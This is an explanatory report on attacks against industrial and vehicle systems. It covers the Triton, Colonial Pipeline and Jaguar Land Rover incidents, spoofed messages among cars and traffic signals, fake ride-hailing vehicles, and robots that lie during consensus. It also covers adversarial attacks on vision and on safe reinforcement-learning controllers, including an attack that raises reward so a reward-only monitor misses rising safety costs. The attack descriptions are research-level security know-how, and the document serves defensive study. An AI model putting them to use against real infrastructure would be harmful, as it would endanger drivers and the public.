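Earlier models ended when a fault occurred or when the safety steps began. Podder and colleagues describe all three diagrams with one shared list of facts, such as "this computer is online". A safety step can then make a fact true that an attack step requires. If $s$ is the set of facts that are currently true, a step is possible when $s$ contains everything it requires, and it changes the set to

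$$s' = (s \setminus \text{facts it makes false}) \cup \text{facts it makes true}$$

A planning program searches for a sequence of steps that ends in disaster. Podder and colleagues proved that a valid plan exists exactly when the model contains such a sequence.

The researchers applied the method to the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that engineers have long used as a benchmark, to find out whether an attacker already in the office network could make the reactor rupture. They simulated the process and built the control network from virtual machines. The model contained 32 faults and about 190 safety steps.

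When the analysis used only the attack graph and the fault tree, the attacker could disturb the reactor's pressure but could not rupture the reactor. When Podder and colleagues added the safety steps, the analysis found a 19-step route to a rupture. After a pressure-sensor fault, the procedure told operators to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation that was normally off the network. Once the workstation was connected, the attacker could reach it and use it to change the controller's pressure setting. Operators who followed the procedure correctly could believe that the plant was recovering normally.

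Skipping the inspection would have closed the attack route, but then nobody would have checked the controller for tampering. Podder and colleagues instead recommend isolating the workstation during the inspection. In the model, this change made the planned attack fail and let the operators keep their inspection. Supporters of better design have this kind of solution in mind, since it removes the conflict and requires only a separate connection.

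The program found the route only because the model already showed that the inspection put the workstation online. If a plant's documents omit such a detail, the search will miss any route that depends on it. Podder and colleagues replayed the route on their test bench, but they did not estimate how often an attacker would be in the right place when the sensor failed. The method covers only known software weaknesses, and experts still have to make the terms in the three diagrams match.

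Computing time is less of an obstacle. The program solved the plant model in 0.8 seconds, and the slowest of 192 test configurations took about 27 minutes.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers of the Petro Rabigh refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. These controllers automatically shut down part of the plant when they detect dangerous conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment, untested in court, alleging that the attackers designed their malware, now known as Triton, to disable the controllers while making them appear to work normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault that made the controllers shut the plant down twice.

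E&E News reports that after the first shutdown, in June, specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, tested one and found nothing very unusual. The plant then restarted. On 4 August the controllers shut part of it down again. This time investigators discovered Triton, and the plant stayed offline for more than a week.

The intruders compromised at least six controllers, but neither account reports an explosion or an injury. The main loss was the week of production. The plant stayed down that long because investigators no longer trusted its safety equipment and feared that the attackers had left other malware behind. The loss is still hard to blame entirely on the response, since the malware triggered the shutdown.

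According to the *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a US defence document, the controllers stopped the plant when a check of their own code failed. There was good reason to keep it closed, because running the refinery would have meant not knowing whether its emergency system worked. Julian Gutmanis, who led the investigation according to E&E News's sources, said the worst case was an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

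The August shutdown probably did more good by exposing the attackers than by averting an accident that evening. E&E News describes it as a last effort to prevent such an explosion, but the same article reports that engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong with the plant and that sources believed the attackers had triggered the controllers by mistake. The June shutdown had stopped the plant in the same way, but engineers treated it as a malfunction and the intruders stayed for about two more months.

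### Colonial Pipeline: stopping before the damage was known

Safety controllers stopped the Petro Rabigh plant automatically, but a person decided to shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Colonial's chief executive gave Congress the timeline in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note from criminals who had encrypted some of the company's computers. A supervisor ordered the shutdown, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May.

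The criminals damaged the company's office systems and collected a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department recovered, as Fortune (2021) reported. The shutdown caused most of the harm to the public. The pipeline can carry more than 100 million gallons a day, so a shutdown of five and a half days could have held back about 550 million gallons, minus whatever staff moved manually. Transport Topics' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Defends Cyberattack Response* reports higher prices and shortages at filling stations, which panic buying made worse.

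Podder and colleagues list the Colonial Pipeline attack among those that spread from office computers to industrial controls. But Blount says staff shut down the pipeline to keep the malware out of the control network, and succeeded. If so, the fuel shortage resulted from the shutdown.

The case for closing the pipeline rests on Blount's testimony that, at 6 a.m., the company did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack* reports that finding out would have taken days, even with the company's backups. In an interview published by WGBH (2021), Blount said that the ransom note had appeared on a screen in the control room, but he testified that it appeared on a system in the office network. A note in the control room would have been a much stronger reason to fear for the pipeline itself.

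Invented numbers show how weak the evidence could have been and still have justified the decision. Suppose that malware in the control network would have put the pipeline out of action for 60 days. Counting only lost days, a shutdown of 5.5 days was worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than

$$\frac{5.5}{60} \approx 9\%$$

The possibility of a spill or a fire would lower that figure. But staying closed is a separate decision from stopping. On the same assumptions, each extra day was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by at least 1.7 percentage points, and another day becomes harder to justify as engineers find more of the system clean.

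Colonial might also have needed less time if it had been better prepared. It had no dedicated plan for ransomware, according to KTVZ. Within hours, staff were running some local lines by hand, so part of the pipeline could work without the suspect network. They also had to collect readings by hand and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the route, because they could not monitor the pipeline through its control system. Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision", but he had reason to defend it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the pipeline had kept running.

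### Jaguar Land Rover: five weeks without cars

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, faced a similar choice after an attack on 31 August 2025. On 2 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced that the company had responded by "proactively shutting down our systems". Three weeks later, JLR extended the halt in production to 1 October. BBC's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack caused UK car production to slump* reports that its factories made no cars in September, which helped cut UK car output by 27%. Production returned to normal capacity only in mid-November, according to GB News' *Jaguar Land Rover sales plummet as cyber attack cripples UK car brand*.

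The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body funded by the insurance industry, put the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cyberattack to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, reports that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations and that most of the loss came from halted production at JLR and its suppliers.

Not all of that can be blamed on JLR's decision. Archie Norman, chairman of the retailer Marks & Spencer, which was itself attacked in 2025, told a UK Parliament committee that any successful attack leads to weeks of rebuilding, "whatever you do". If JLR would have needed three of its five weeks to rebuild anyway, the shutdown accounts for only the other two. The shutdown may even have shortened the halt by stopping the attackers from damaging more systems. JLR's statements do not give enough information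 to separate the effects of the shutdown from those of the attack.

Some specialists defended the decision at the time. In ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover “did the right thing” shutting down systems*, Oakley Cox, a specialist in operational technology, said the shutdown suggested that the attackers might have been after the systems that run the factories. That inference starts from the shutdown, so it cannot show that the shutdown was necessary. But in late October, Reinsurance News reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate could still rise if those systems had been badly affected. If outside experts were still unsure about the damage after almost two months, JLR's managers can hardly have known its extent on the first day.

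Defenders who notice an attack early can respond more narrowly. The Co-op, a British retailer, was attacked in April 2025. Rob Elsey, one of its executives, told members of the UK Parliament that the company saw malicious activity on an employee's account within minutes and that its defences restricted the account at once. The Co-op is only loosely comparable to JLR, because the two businesses are very different and the intruders may have got further into JLR's systems before anyone noticed.

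JLR also bore only part of the cost of its decision. ORX's *Jaguar Land Rover loses up to GBP 260 million after cyberattack* (2026) gives the company's own figure of up to £260 million, about a seventh of the national estimate, although the two may not count the same kinds of loss. Many small suppliers had no other major customer, and the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan largely for their benefit. A company that counts only its own losses may shut down too readily and spend too little on separating its factories from its office network. The Cyber Monitoring Centre recommended more separation, which would let a company switch off infected computers while its production lines keep running.

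## How one attack spreads through a group of vehicles or robots

Vehicles that share a road depend on each other, because a car that stops changes what the cars around it can safely do. A rule that protects one machine can therefore leave a whole group stuck, and an attacker who deceives one machine may disrupt many others. Similarly, when Jaguar Land Rover stopped its factories, its suppliers lost work although nobody had attacked them.

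### Four cars at a crossing

Four cars arrive together at a crossing without signals, one from each direction. Each follows the sensible rule of giving way to the car on its right. The car from the south waits for the one from the east, which waits for the one from the north, which waits for the one from the west, which waits for the one from the south, so none can move.

Computer scientists call this a deadlock. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) applies the four standard conditions for a deadlock to cars that negotiate by radio:

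- Only one car may use the crossing at a time.
- A car keeps the permissions it has collected while it waits for the rest.
- Nobody can take a permission away.
- The waiting forms a circle.

A deadlock requires four conditions to hold at once, so removing any one of them prevents it. Designers cannot remove mutual exclusion, the rule that only one car may use a given space at a time, because it prevents collisions. They can break the circular wait, in which each car needs a permission that another holds, by making the car with the newest request back off until another car has collected every permission it needs.

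Identical cars with identical rules will keep making the same choice, so a tie-break needs something that differs between them, such as arrival time or a random number. Suppose each car draws a number and the highest goes first. If the car from the west wins, it crosses. The car from the north then has nobody on its right and can follow, then the car from the east, then the car from the south. One exception to the rule is enough to let all four cars through, and if each takes four seconds, the crossing is empty after 16 seconds.

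Cars can also break a tie without messages. In the simulations in *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019), a car in a deadlock could accelerate with a probability of 0.25. If four cars did this independently, exactly one would start in 42% of attempts, none in 32%, and two or more in 26%. Cars that start together have to brake again. Comparing numbers avoids these false starts only if every car receives the same numbers.

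Giving one car priority may not end a deadlock once the cars have entered the crossing. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes four cars that each occupy the space another needs, so none can move forward, whichever has priority. In *A-DRIVE* (2022), a car that yields can also reverse. Cars inside the crossing have priority over those outside, because at least one car inside must leave to end the deadlock. If several cars inside block each other, the one that would lose the most by yielding goes first.

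### False claims to priority

An attacker can abuse a tie-break by claiming priority and then not moving. This blocks the other cars if a car keeps its permission until it releases it or leaves the crossing. A time limit reduces the damage. Suppose the others stop waiting for a car after ten seconds, and the attacker makes a new claim after each honest car has crossed. One car then gets through every 14 seconds instead of every four, so the flow falls from 900 cars an hour to about 257. A shorter limit would help, but the cars might then stop waiting for an honest driver who has paused in the crossing for a pedestrian.

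Contradictory messages are more dangerous. Suppose the car from the north draws 8, the car from the west draws 6, and the others draw less, so the car from the north should go first. If an attacker sends the car from the west a forged message that the car from the north drew 2, both cars will proceed as if they had priority. If each accelerates at 2 m/s² and their paths meet after 8 m, they collide in under three seconds, each travelling at 20 km/h.

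Cars that also watch each other with their own sensors could avoid the crash. If both notice the conflict after one second and brake, each has moved only about a metre. They are then delayed by another stand-off, slightly further into the crossing.

A compromised car could get past authentication by signing two different numbers and sending one to each of two neighbours. The neighbours could expose it by passing on what they received, since two different numbers signed by the same car prove that it sent false data. This check requires another round of messages before any car moves. *Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari, 2021) presents software, tested in simulation, that detects and estimates false data in the messages between cars at a crossing without signs or signals.

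### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

A *platoon* is a line of vehicles that follow each other under automatic control, often using radio messages. Designers aim for *string stability*, which *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes as preventing disturbances from growing as they travel down the line. A 1 m/s drop in speed grows to 6.7 m/s twenty cars back if each car's change in speed is 10% larger than that of the car ahead, but shrinks to 0.12 m/s if each change is 10% smaller.

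A simple model shows why string stability depends on the gap. Suppose each car chooses its speed so that its gap equals $h$ seconds of travel, but reacts after a delay of $T$ seconds. The speed $v_i$ of car $i$ then follows

$$\dot v_i(t+T) = \frac{v_{i-1}(t) - v_i(t)}{h}$$

If the car ahead speeds up and slows down at frequency $\omega$, the following car's oscillation is larger or smaller by a factor of

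$$|G(\omega)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (h\omega)^2 - 2h\omega \sin(\omega T)}}$$

The factor never exceeds 1 if $h\omega \ge 2\sin(\omega T)$ at every frequency, which is true exactly when

$$h \ge 2T$$

The time gap must therefore be at least twice the delay. A car that reacts in half a second needs a gap of one second. With a gap of 0.8 seconds, the worst oscillation grows by about 12% per car and triples over ten cars. A hostile driver at the front can choose the frequency that grows fastest, whereas random disturbances contain a mixture of frequencies.

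Radio messages can shorten the delay because a car can announce that it is braking before the car behind measures any change. If messages cut the delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds, the minimum gap in the model falls from 1 second to 0.4. At 15 m/s, this raises the lane's capacity from 2,700 cars an hour to about 4,900. Cars that stop relying on the messages have to return to the longer gap, so an attacker can cut capacity by 45% just by casting doubt on the messages.

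Lengthening the gaps also disturbs the line of cars. Each gap has to grow by 9 m, so the last car in a line of ten must fall back 81 m. If the cars do this abruptly, they create the kind of braking wave that the longer gaps are meant to prevent.

Simulations by Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, give some idea of how much traffic slows when cars keep longer gaps. Ten cars drove around a 300 m ring, five of them with adaptive cruise control. The simulated electric cars aimed for a time gap of 1.63 seconds, and the simulated petrol cars aimed for 2.20 seconds. With no attack, the average speed was 15.0 m/s with the electric cars and 11.5 m/s with the petrol cars, which corresponds to about 1,800 and 1,380 cars an hour. The longer gap explains only part of the difference, because the petrol cars also accelerated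 more slowly and left more space when stationary.

### False and late messages

Like errors in distance readings, false messages can cause a crash or a delay, depending on whether they make a vehicle speed up or slow down. In a simulated platoon described in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), false messages told the fifth car that the three vehicles it was following were 80 m farther ahead than they really were. It accelerated, and a rear-end collision followed. In another run, the messages reported a tenth of those vehicles' true speed. The fifth car slowed down, and the sixth reached the 600 m mark 3.87 seconds late, a delay of about 5%.

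*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) traces such an attack in simulation, from the false message to the vehicle's movement. A stationary car sent a false speed report, and a following car accelerated from 0.57 m/s and hit it at 6.57 m/s. Flooding the network involved the most messages of any attack, 234,637, but other attacks increased collisions by more. In a test that combined several attacks, seven collisions were linked to the attacks, but the total number of collisions was the same as with no attack. The attacks apparently changed how the traffic moved, which prevented about as many ordinary collisions as the attacks caused.

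The position of the attacked cars can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues delayed the information reaching some of the cars on their ring by six to nine seconds. No cars collided when three attacked cars were spread around the ring, but when two of the three were next to each other, cars collided at every delay tested. With a six-second delay, petrol cars crashed about 20 seconds into the attack and electric cars after about 26.

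The cars between the attacked ones still had correct information and probably absorbed some of the error. If so, mixed traffic has a protection that a uniform fleet lacks, because a flaw shared by every car in a platoon would leave no unaffected cars in between to absorb the error.

### Sharing plans as well as positions

Cars would have less need for longer gaps if each message stayed useful when the next one was late. Suppose a car reports its position and speed and then brakes at 3 m/s². If its next message arrives two seconds late, a car behind that assumes constant speed will place it 6 m too far ahead and overestimate its speed by 6 m/s. If the first message had included the plan to brake, the car behind would have had the correct position throughout.

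In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a real car. The car drove itself along a 230 m test lane behind a simulated car, and in half of the tests a second simulated car followed it. Messages between the real and simulated cars passed through a roadside radio unit. The researchers first overloaded the unit with junk traffic to measure the delays this caused, then reproduced delays of up to two seconds in the driving tests.

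The study compared three controllers in 13 attack scenarios with two cars and 13 with three. The first controller received only the front car's current position, speed and acceleration. The second also received the front car's planned movements for the next 16 seconds. The third used the time stamp on each message to work out which part of the plan was current, and assumed that the front car would stop when the plan ran out.

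| | Current state only | Shared plan | Shared plan with time stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, two cars | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Trials with a collision, three cars | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest increase in speed error | 92.9% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Largest increase in control effort | 101.6% | 76.0% | 109.4% |

Control effort measures how hard the car accelerates and brakes. The third controller was the most cautious and needed the most effort under the worst attack, but it prevented no more collisions than the second, which prevented them all. It might do better when delays last longer than the plan, which never happened in these tests.

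Sharing plans takes little bandwidth. Each message was 272 bytes, and sending 20 a second used about 44 kilobits per second. The results support the third view, since the cars became safer without leaving the longer gaps that distrust would require. But these tests only delayed messages and never falsified them. A compromised car could send a false plan, and an uncompromised car may have to abandon its plan in an emergency. Gupta and colleagues also tested only cars following each other, not crossings or lane changes.

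### One parked car and a traffic signal

Cars can also affect each other through a shared controller. I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, plans green lights from the positions and speeds that cars report by radio. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, found that false reports from a single car could make total delay longer than it would be without I-SIG.

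With the default settings, the attack raised total delay by up to 68.1%. Compared with a crossing that did not use I-SIG, the delay was

$$(1 - 0.266)(1 + 0.681) \approx 1.234$$

times as long, or 23.4% worse. Authentication would not have helped, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's car had a valid certificate and lied only about its position and speed.

One car had so much influence because the roadside computer plans only a short way ahead, a compromise its designers made because it has only a few seconds to make each plan. With such a short plan, the software's first priority is to leave as few cars unserved as possible. If a car claims it will arrive late, the software may extend a green light for it while real cars wait on the other roads.

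Looking further ahead nearly removed this weakness, but only if every car had a radio. Government estimates suggest equipping 95% of cars with radios could take 25 to 30 years. Until then, I-SIG must use the position of the farthest stopped car with a radio to estimate how many cars without radios are queuing. A false report of a stopped car far from the crossing therefore makes the software estimate a long queue in front of that car.

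| Share of cars with radios | Extra delay, short plans (default) | Extra delay, longer plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

These figures come from hour-long simulations of a real crossing, using traffic volumes counted from video. With longer plans, the attack's effects built up. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their short lane and blocked the lanes beside it. The software estimated that more than 80 cars were queuing to go straight on, so it gave the left turn the shortest green light allowed. In one run, a trip that normally took half a minute took more than seven minutes for 22% of the cars that arrived after the jam began.

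The software allowed for queues it could not confirm because it could not detect drivers without radios. If it ignored all such queues, an attacker would have less influence, but many of those drivers would wait longer even when nobody was attacking.

Later studies assumed that the attacker knows less. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks on I-SIG by someone who has no access to its control logic and has to approximate it. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated a crossing in Cologne whose controller had learned its timings by trial and error. The attacker could only exaggerate the queue on one road.

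The average wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds with up to ten false cars in each of the road's two lanes, and to 27.2 seconds with up to twenty. The added delay was on the other three roads. In the milder attack, the average wait there rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell slightly. An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the longest possible queue did at least as much damage.

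Even so, an operator who suspected false reports and switched from the learned controller to fixed timings would have increased the delay. With fixed timings, drivers waited 38.9 seconds on average at the same crossing, longer than they did with the learned controller under either attack. I-SIG's drivers, by contrast, would have been better off without the system while it was under attack. Whether a fallback helps depends on how well it performs, so an operator has to measure that in advance.

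### Checking the reports at a crossing

Roadside cameras and lidars can check only some of the reports, because they typically see about 100 m, while cars report by radio from 300 m or more. The most damaging false reports come from the far end of that range. Shen, Wan and colleagues extended the check with a model of how drivers follow each other (*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*). Their software starts from cars that the sensors can see, estimates where the cars behind them should be, and flags those whose reports do not fit. It then recalculates the signal plan without each flagged car to measure how much that car affects the plan.

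In simulation, the software detected at least 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 7%. When every car had a radio, it detected all the attacks with no false positives. Running it live, with only a few seconds of later sensor data, raised the false positive rate by up to five percentage points.

A traffic signal has more time to check reports than a car that must decide whether to brake. The jam took about 18 minutes to build up, so the signal's software could wait several seconds for better evidence. A mistake also does less harm, because the signal can ignore a report from an uncompromised car without stopping that car.

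Flaws in the signal software itself can cause danger as well as delay. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) reports 17 flaws in three controllers, two of which had been through field trials. Some flaws left one direction waiting indefinitely. Others shortened the time for pedestrians to cross or gave conflicting directions a green light together. Seven of the 17 arose without an attacker, in ordinary operation or after a fault. The tests covered only the software. The cabinet beside a real crossing normally contains a separate monitor that switches the lights to flashing when it detects conflicting greens. That would prevent the most dangerous outcome, but drivers would have to take turns, so an attacker who could trigger the monitor would still slow traffic.

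### Drivers who accept jobs and never arrive

Riley Walz's prank used fake customers to tie up cars. An attacker could also use vehicles that report false locations to keep customers waiting. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2025) simulates a ride service in which some vehicles in the fleet falsely report that they are already at a customer's pickup point. The dispatcher gives them the job because they seem closest, but they never collect the customer, who eventually cancels.

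An operator who watches only the number of waiting customers may not notice. If at most $A$ customers order a ride each minute and each cancels after $W$ minutes, the number waiting can never exceed roughly

$$A \times W$$

If one order arrives each minute and customers cancel after waiting 20 minutes, the queue stays at about 20 customers and looks stable even if the service never picks anyone up. Francos and colleagues therefore add the total number of cancellations to their measure, so that it keeps growing as long as customers keep cancelling.

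Researchers used taxi records from San Francisco's financial district to simulate four days of orders, about one a minute, and repeated each test 100 times. In two of the dispatch methods, 35 honest vehicles were enough to serve the area when every vehicle cooperated. The researchers then added 15, 35 or 105 hostile vehicles without removing any honest ones. Cancellations kept accumulating even though there were enough honest vehicles, so the harm came entirely from bad assignments.

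The dispatch method changed how the attack worked. One method reconsidered every assignment each minute until pickup. This helps an honest fleet respond to new orders, but false reports could repeatedly redirect honest vehicles to different customers. This method was especially vulnerable to attackers who knew the fleet's positions and the dispatcher's rules. Another method kept each assignment until pickup, which prevented the redirection, but a customer assigned to a hostile vehicle had to wait until the order expired.

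A dispatcher could withdraw a job from any vehicle that reports arriving but does not collect its customer within a few minutes. Some honest vehicles would lose jobs this way, because a car stuck around the corner can look the same to the dispatcher as one that falsely reported its arrival. Shorter deadlines do not help either, because when Francos and colleagues halved the waiting time, customers kept cancelling even though every vehicle was honest.

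### Reaching agreement when some robots lie

A group without a dispatcher has to exchange messages to agree on things such as a meeting point, a common speed or the time. In ordinary *consensus*, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values. One robot that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others' values to its own.

*Resilient consensus* limits this influence. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR) rule is designed for at most $F$ hostile robots. Each robot discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest.

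Suppose $F = 1$, a robot's value is 10 and its neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 100. The robot discards 9 and 100 and moves to the average of 10, 11 and 12, which is 11. Averaging all five values would have moved it to 28.4. The group settles on a value within the range of the honest robots' starting values, but not necessarily on their average, because a discarded value, such as the 9, may have come from an honest robot.

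The rule can stop a group from agreeing even when no robot is hostile. For example, ten robots might be split into two groups of five, where each robot can talk to the four others in its own group and to exactly one in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each robot discards the single value it hears from the other group as suspicious. Both groups then keep their starting values and never agree, even though each robot's caution is reasonable.

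This network would usually count as well connected, since any four robots could fail and the rest could still reach each other. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues note in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (2013) that ordinary connectivity is the wrong measure for such rules. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a different property, *network robustness*, and derived the exact condition under which W-MSR works, according to *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022).

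For up to $F$ hostile robots in the whole network, the condition concerns every possible pair of separate groups. At least one of these must be true:

- Every robot in the first group has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside it.
- Every robot in the second group has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside it.
- At least $F+1$ robots, counting both groups, have that many neighbours outside their own group.

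A robot with $F+1$ neighbours outside its group keeps at least one outside value after discarding $F$, so it can still move towards the others. The two groups of five fail this condition when $F = 1$, because each robot has only one outside neighbour.

*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) presents a computer-checked proof of W-MSR and its conditions. The proof guarantees that the honest robots' values get ever closer, but not that they agree by a deadline.

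This protection requires more communication links, because every robot must have at least $2F$ neighbours, and often more. A team of 20 robots needs only 19 links for ordinary consensus, but at least 40 to withstand two hostile members. A platoon in which each car receives data only from the car ahead cannot use the rule.

The discard rule also slows agreement, even if nobody ever attacks the robots. Suppose each robot in the example has a second link to the other group and weights all the values equally. With ordinary averaging, the difference between the groups shrinks to 3/7 of its size in each round and falls below 1% of its starting value after 6 rounds. With the discard rule, each robot ignores one of its two neighbours in the other group, so the difference shrinks only to 2/3 of its size in each round and takes 12 rounds to fall below 1%.

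Physical robots face another constraint because their communication links change as they move. A search team covers more ground when its members spread out, but robots that move out of radio range lose contact with their neighbours, and the network may no longer meet the condition. The team then has to stay closer together and search more slowly, or accept protection against fewer hostile members.

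## How to measure safety and performance together

Engineers who test only safety or only performance can choose a design that is useless or dangerous, since a parked car passes every collision test and a reckless car can pass every speed test. They can also misjudge an attack, because one that leaves the collision rate unchanged may have stopped half the cars.

An attack can even lower the collision rate. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked the camera images of a simulated car trying to move into the left lane. Collisions fell from 3.1% to 1.9% of the lane changes the software planned. But the software found a path in only 70.3% of the scenes, down from 89.8%, so the car collided less often partly because it attempted fewer lane changes.

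### Detection accuracy and driving safety

Researchers used to judge an attack on a car's vision mainly by how many objects it made the software misidentify. Zhang and colleagues tested whether that was a good guide to danger. They ran two camera-based detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, on 600 recorded road scenes and passed the results to a planner, which had to find a path to a point 15 m ahead. They tested two attacks, one that changed every pixel slightly and one that added a small patch to the image. The table gives results for a car staying in its lane, along with the detectors' precision on the easiest objects.

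| Attack | Detector | Detection precision | Scenes with a collision-free plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight change to every pixel | DSGN | 70.9% → 22.0% | 95.8% → 96.0% |
| Patch in a random place | Stereo R-CNN | 56.5% → 53.2% | 95.3% → 80.1% |
| Patch in the direction of travel | Stereo R-CNN | 56.5% → 47.8% | 95.3% → 54.7% |

The pixel changes ruined detection but hardly affected driving, because they mostly created ghost objects beside the road, where the car was not going. A patch created only a few ghosts, but it disrupted driving more because some of them were in the car's path. In example scenes, the roadside ghosts disappeared when the researchers replaced the roadside texture with that of the road surface, which suggests that a plain surface is harder to disturb.

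At its strongest, however, the pixel attack raised Stereo R-CNN's collision rate in right lane changes from 3.3% to 11.3%. The patches reduced safety less than it appears from the table. With a patch in the direction of travel, the share of scenes with a collision-free plan fell by 40.6 percentage points, but 38.9 of those points were scenes in which the planner found no path. Zhang and colleagues count a missing path as a safety risk, but a car without a path would often stop, so their combined measure doesn't show that this attack mostly reduced performance.

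These detectors are now old, and researchers have long known that more accurate detection does not always make driving safer. But *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* found in 2024 that studies of sensor attacks still measured success in very different ways and rarely showed whether the attacks would make the car do anything dangerous.

### An attack that makes the reward look good

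In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. *Safe reinforcement learning* adds a second quantity, a cost that builds up whenever the machine breaks a safety rule. The software looks for the policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa$$

where $V_r$ is the expected reward, $V_c$ the expected cost and $\kappa$ the highest cost allowed.

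Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied an attacker who can slightly change what a reinforcement learning policy observes. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the cost limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best safe one. An attacker can therefore make a machine unsafe by steering it towards actions that earn more reward.

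In one simulated task, a car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost if it crossed them or broke a speed limit.

| Attack | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.2 |
| Changes the car's actions as much as possible in risky situations | 559 | 3.7 |
| Raises the cost | 625 | 184 |
| Raises the reward | 625 | 184 |

An operator who monitored only the reward would think the car had improved by 11%. An attack designed to disrupt the machine's actions everywhere lowered the reward but often failed to raise the cost, probably because a machine that performs badly may also avoid danger.

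Under attack, the reward rose in four of the six tasks that Liu and colleagues report. It fell sharply in the other two, so an operator could have noticed the attack. In one of those two, a car had to circle inside a safe area, and its reward fell from 447 to 296 while its cost rose from 1.3 to 89.

Liu and colleagues then trained the software while attacking it. On the speed task, the cost under the reward-raising attack fell from 184 to 0.04, but the reward without an attack was 11% lower. On the circling task, the cost fell from 89 to 1.7, but the car lost more than a third of its normal reward.

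Two other training methods produced controllers that were safe but did very little. On a task with a four-legged robot, they kept the cost at zero under every attack listed, but the robot earned a reward of less than 1, compared with 187 for ordinary training. These two methods would have ranked as the safest if Liu and colleagues had not excluded any controller that earned less than 30% of the ordinary reward.

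Training under attack can be expensive or dangerous on a real machine, so *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that learns only from data recorded without attacks. Findings differ on which defence works best. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that training under attack protected better than regularisation, which penalises the software for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that a form of regularisation made attacks less damaging, while training under attack gave inconsistent protection.

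In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an attack designed to lower the reward and raise the safety cost at the same time, with changes that can grow from one moment to the next. They tested it on software trained against the older, cost-raising attack. Under the new attack, the safety cost was 25 instead of 9 on one task and 29 instead of 5 on another, but it hardly changed on the other two.

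Xu and colleagues' defence kept the cost below 4 on all four tasks under the new attack. But under the older attack, it had a higher cost than the older defence on every task, so each defence did better against the attack it was designed for. The new attack was meant to lower the reward of Xu and colleagues' software but raised it on all four tasks, so a stronger attack on that software may exist.

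### An intersection with ghosts

*DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) measured collisions, delay and discomfort in the same experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car crossing a four-way intersection without signals. A language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, chose manoeuvres such as waiting or accelerating. A separate monitor predicted whether each choice would be safe and applied the emergency brake if not. The researchers chose a language model because such models are relatively weak at this task, so the results do not show how well a commercial car would perform.

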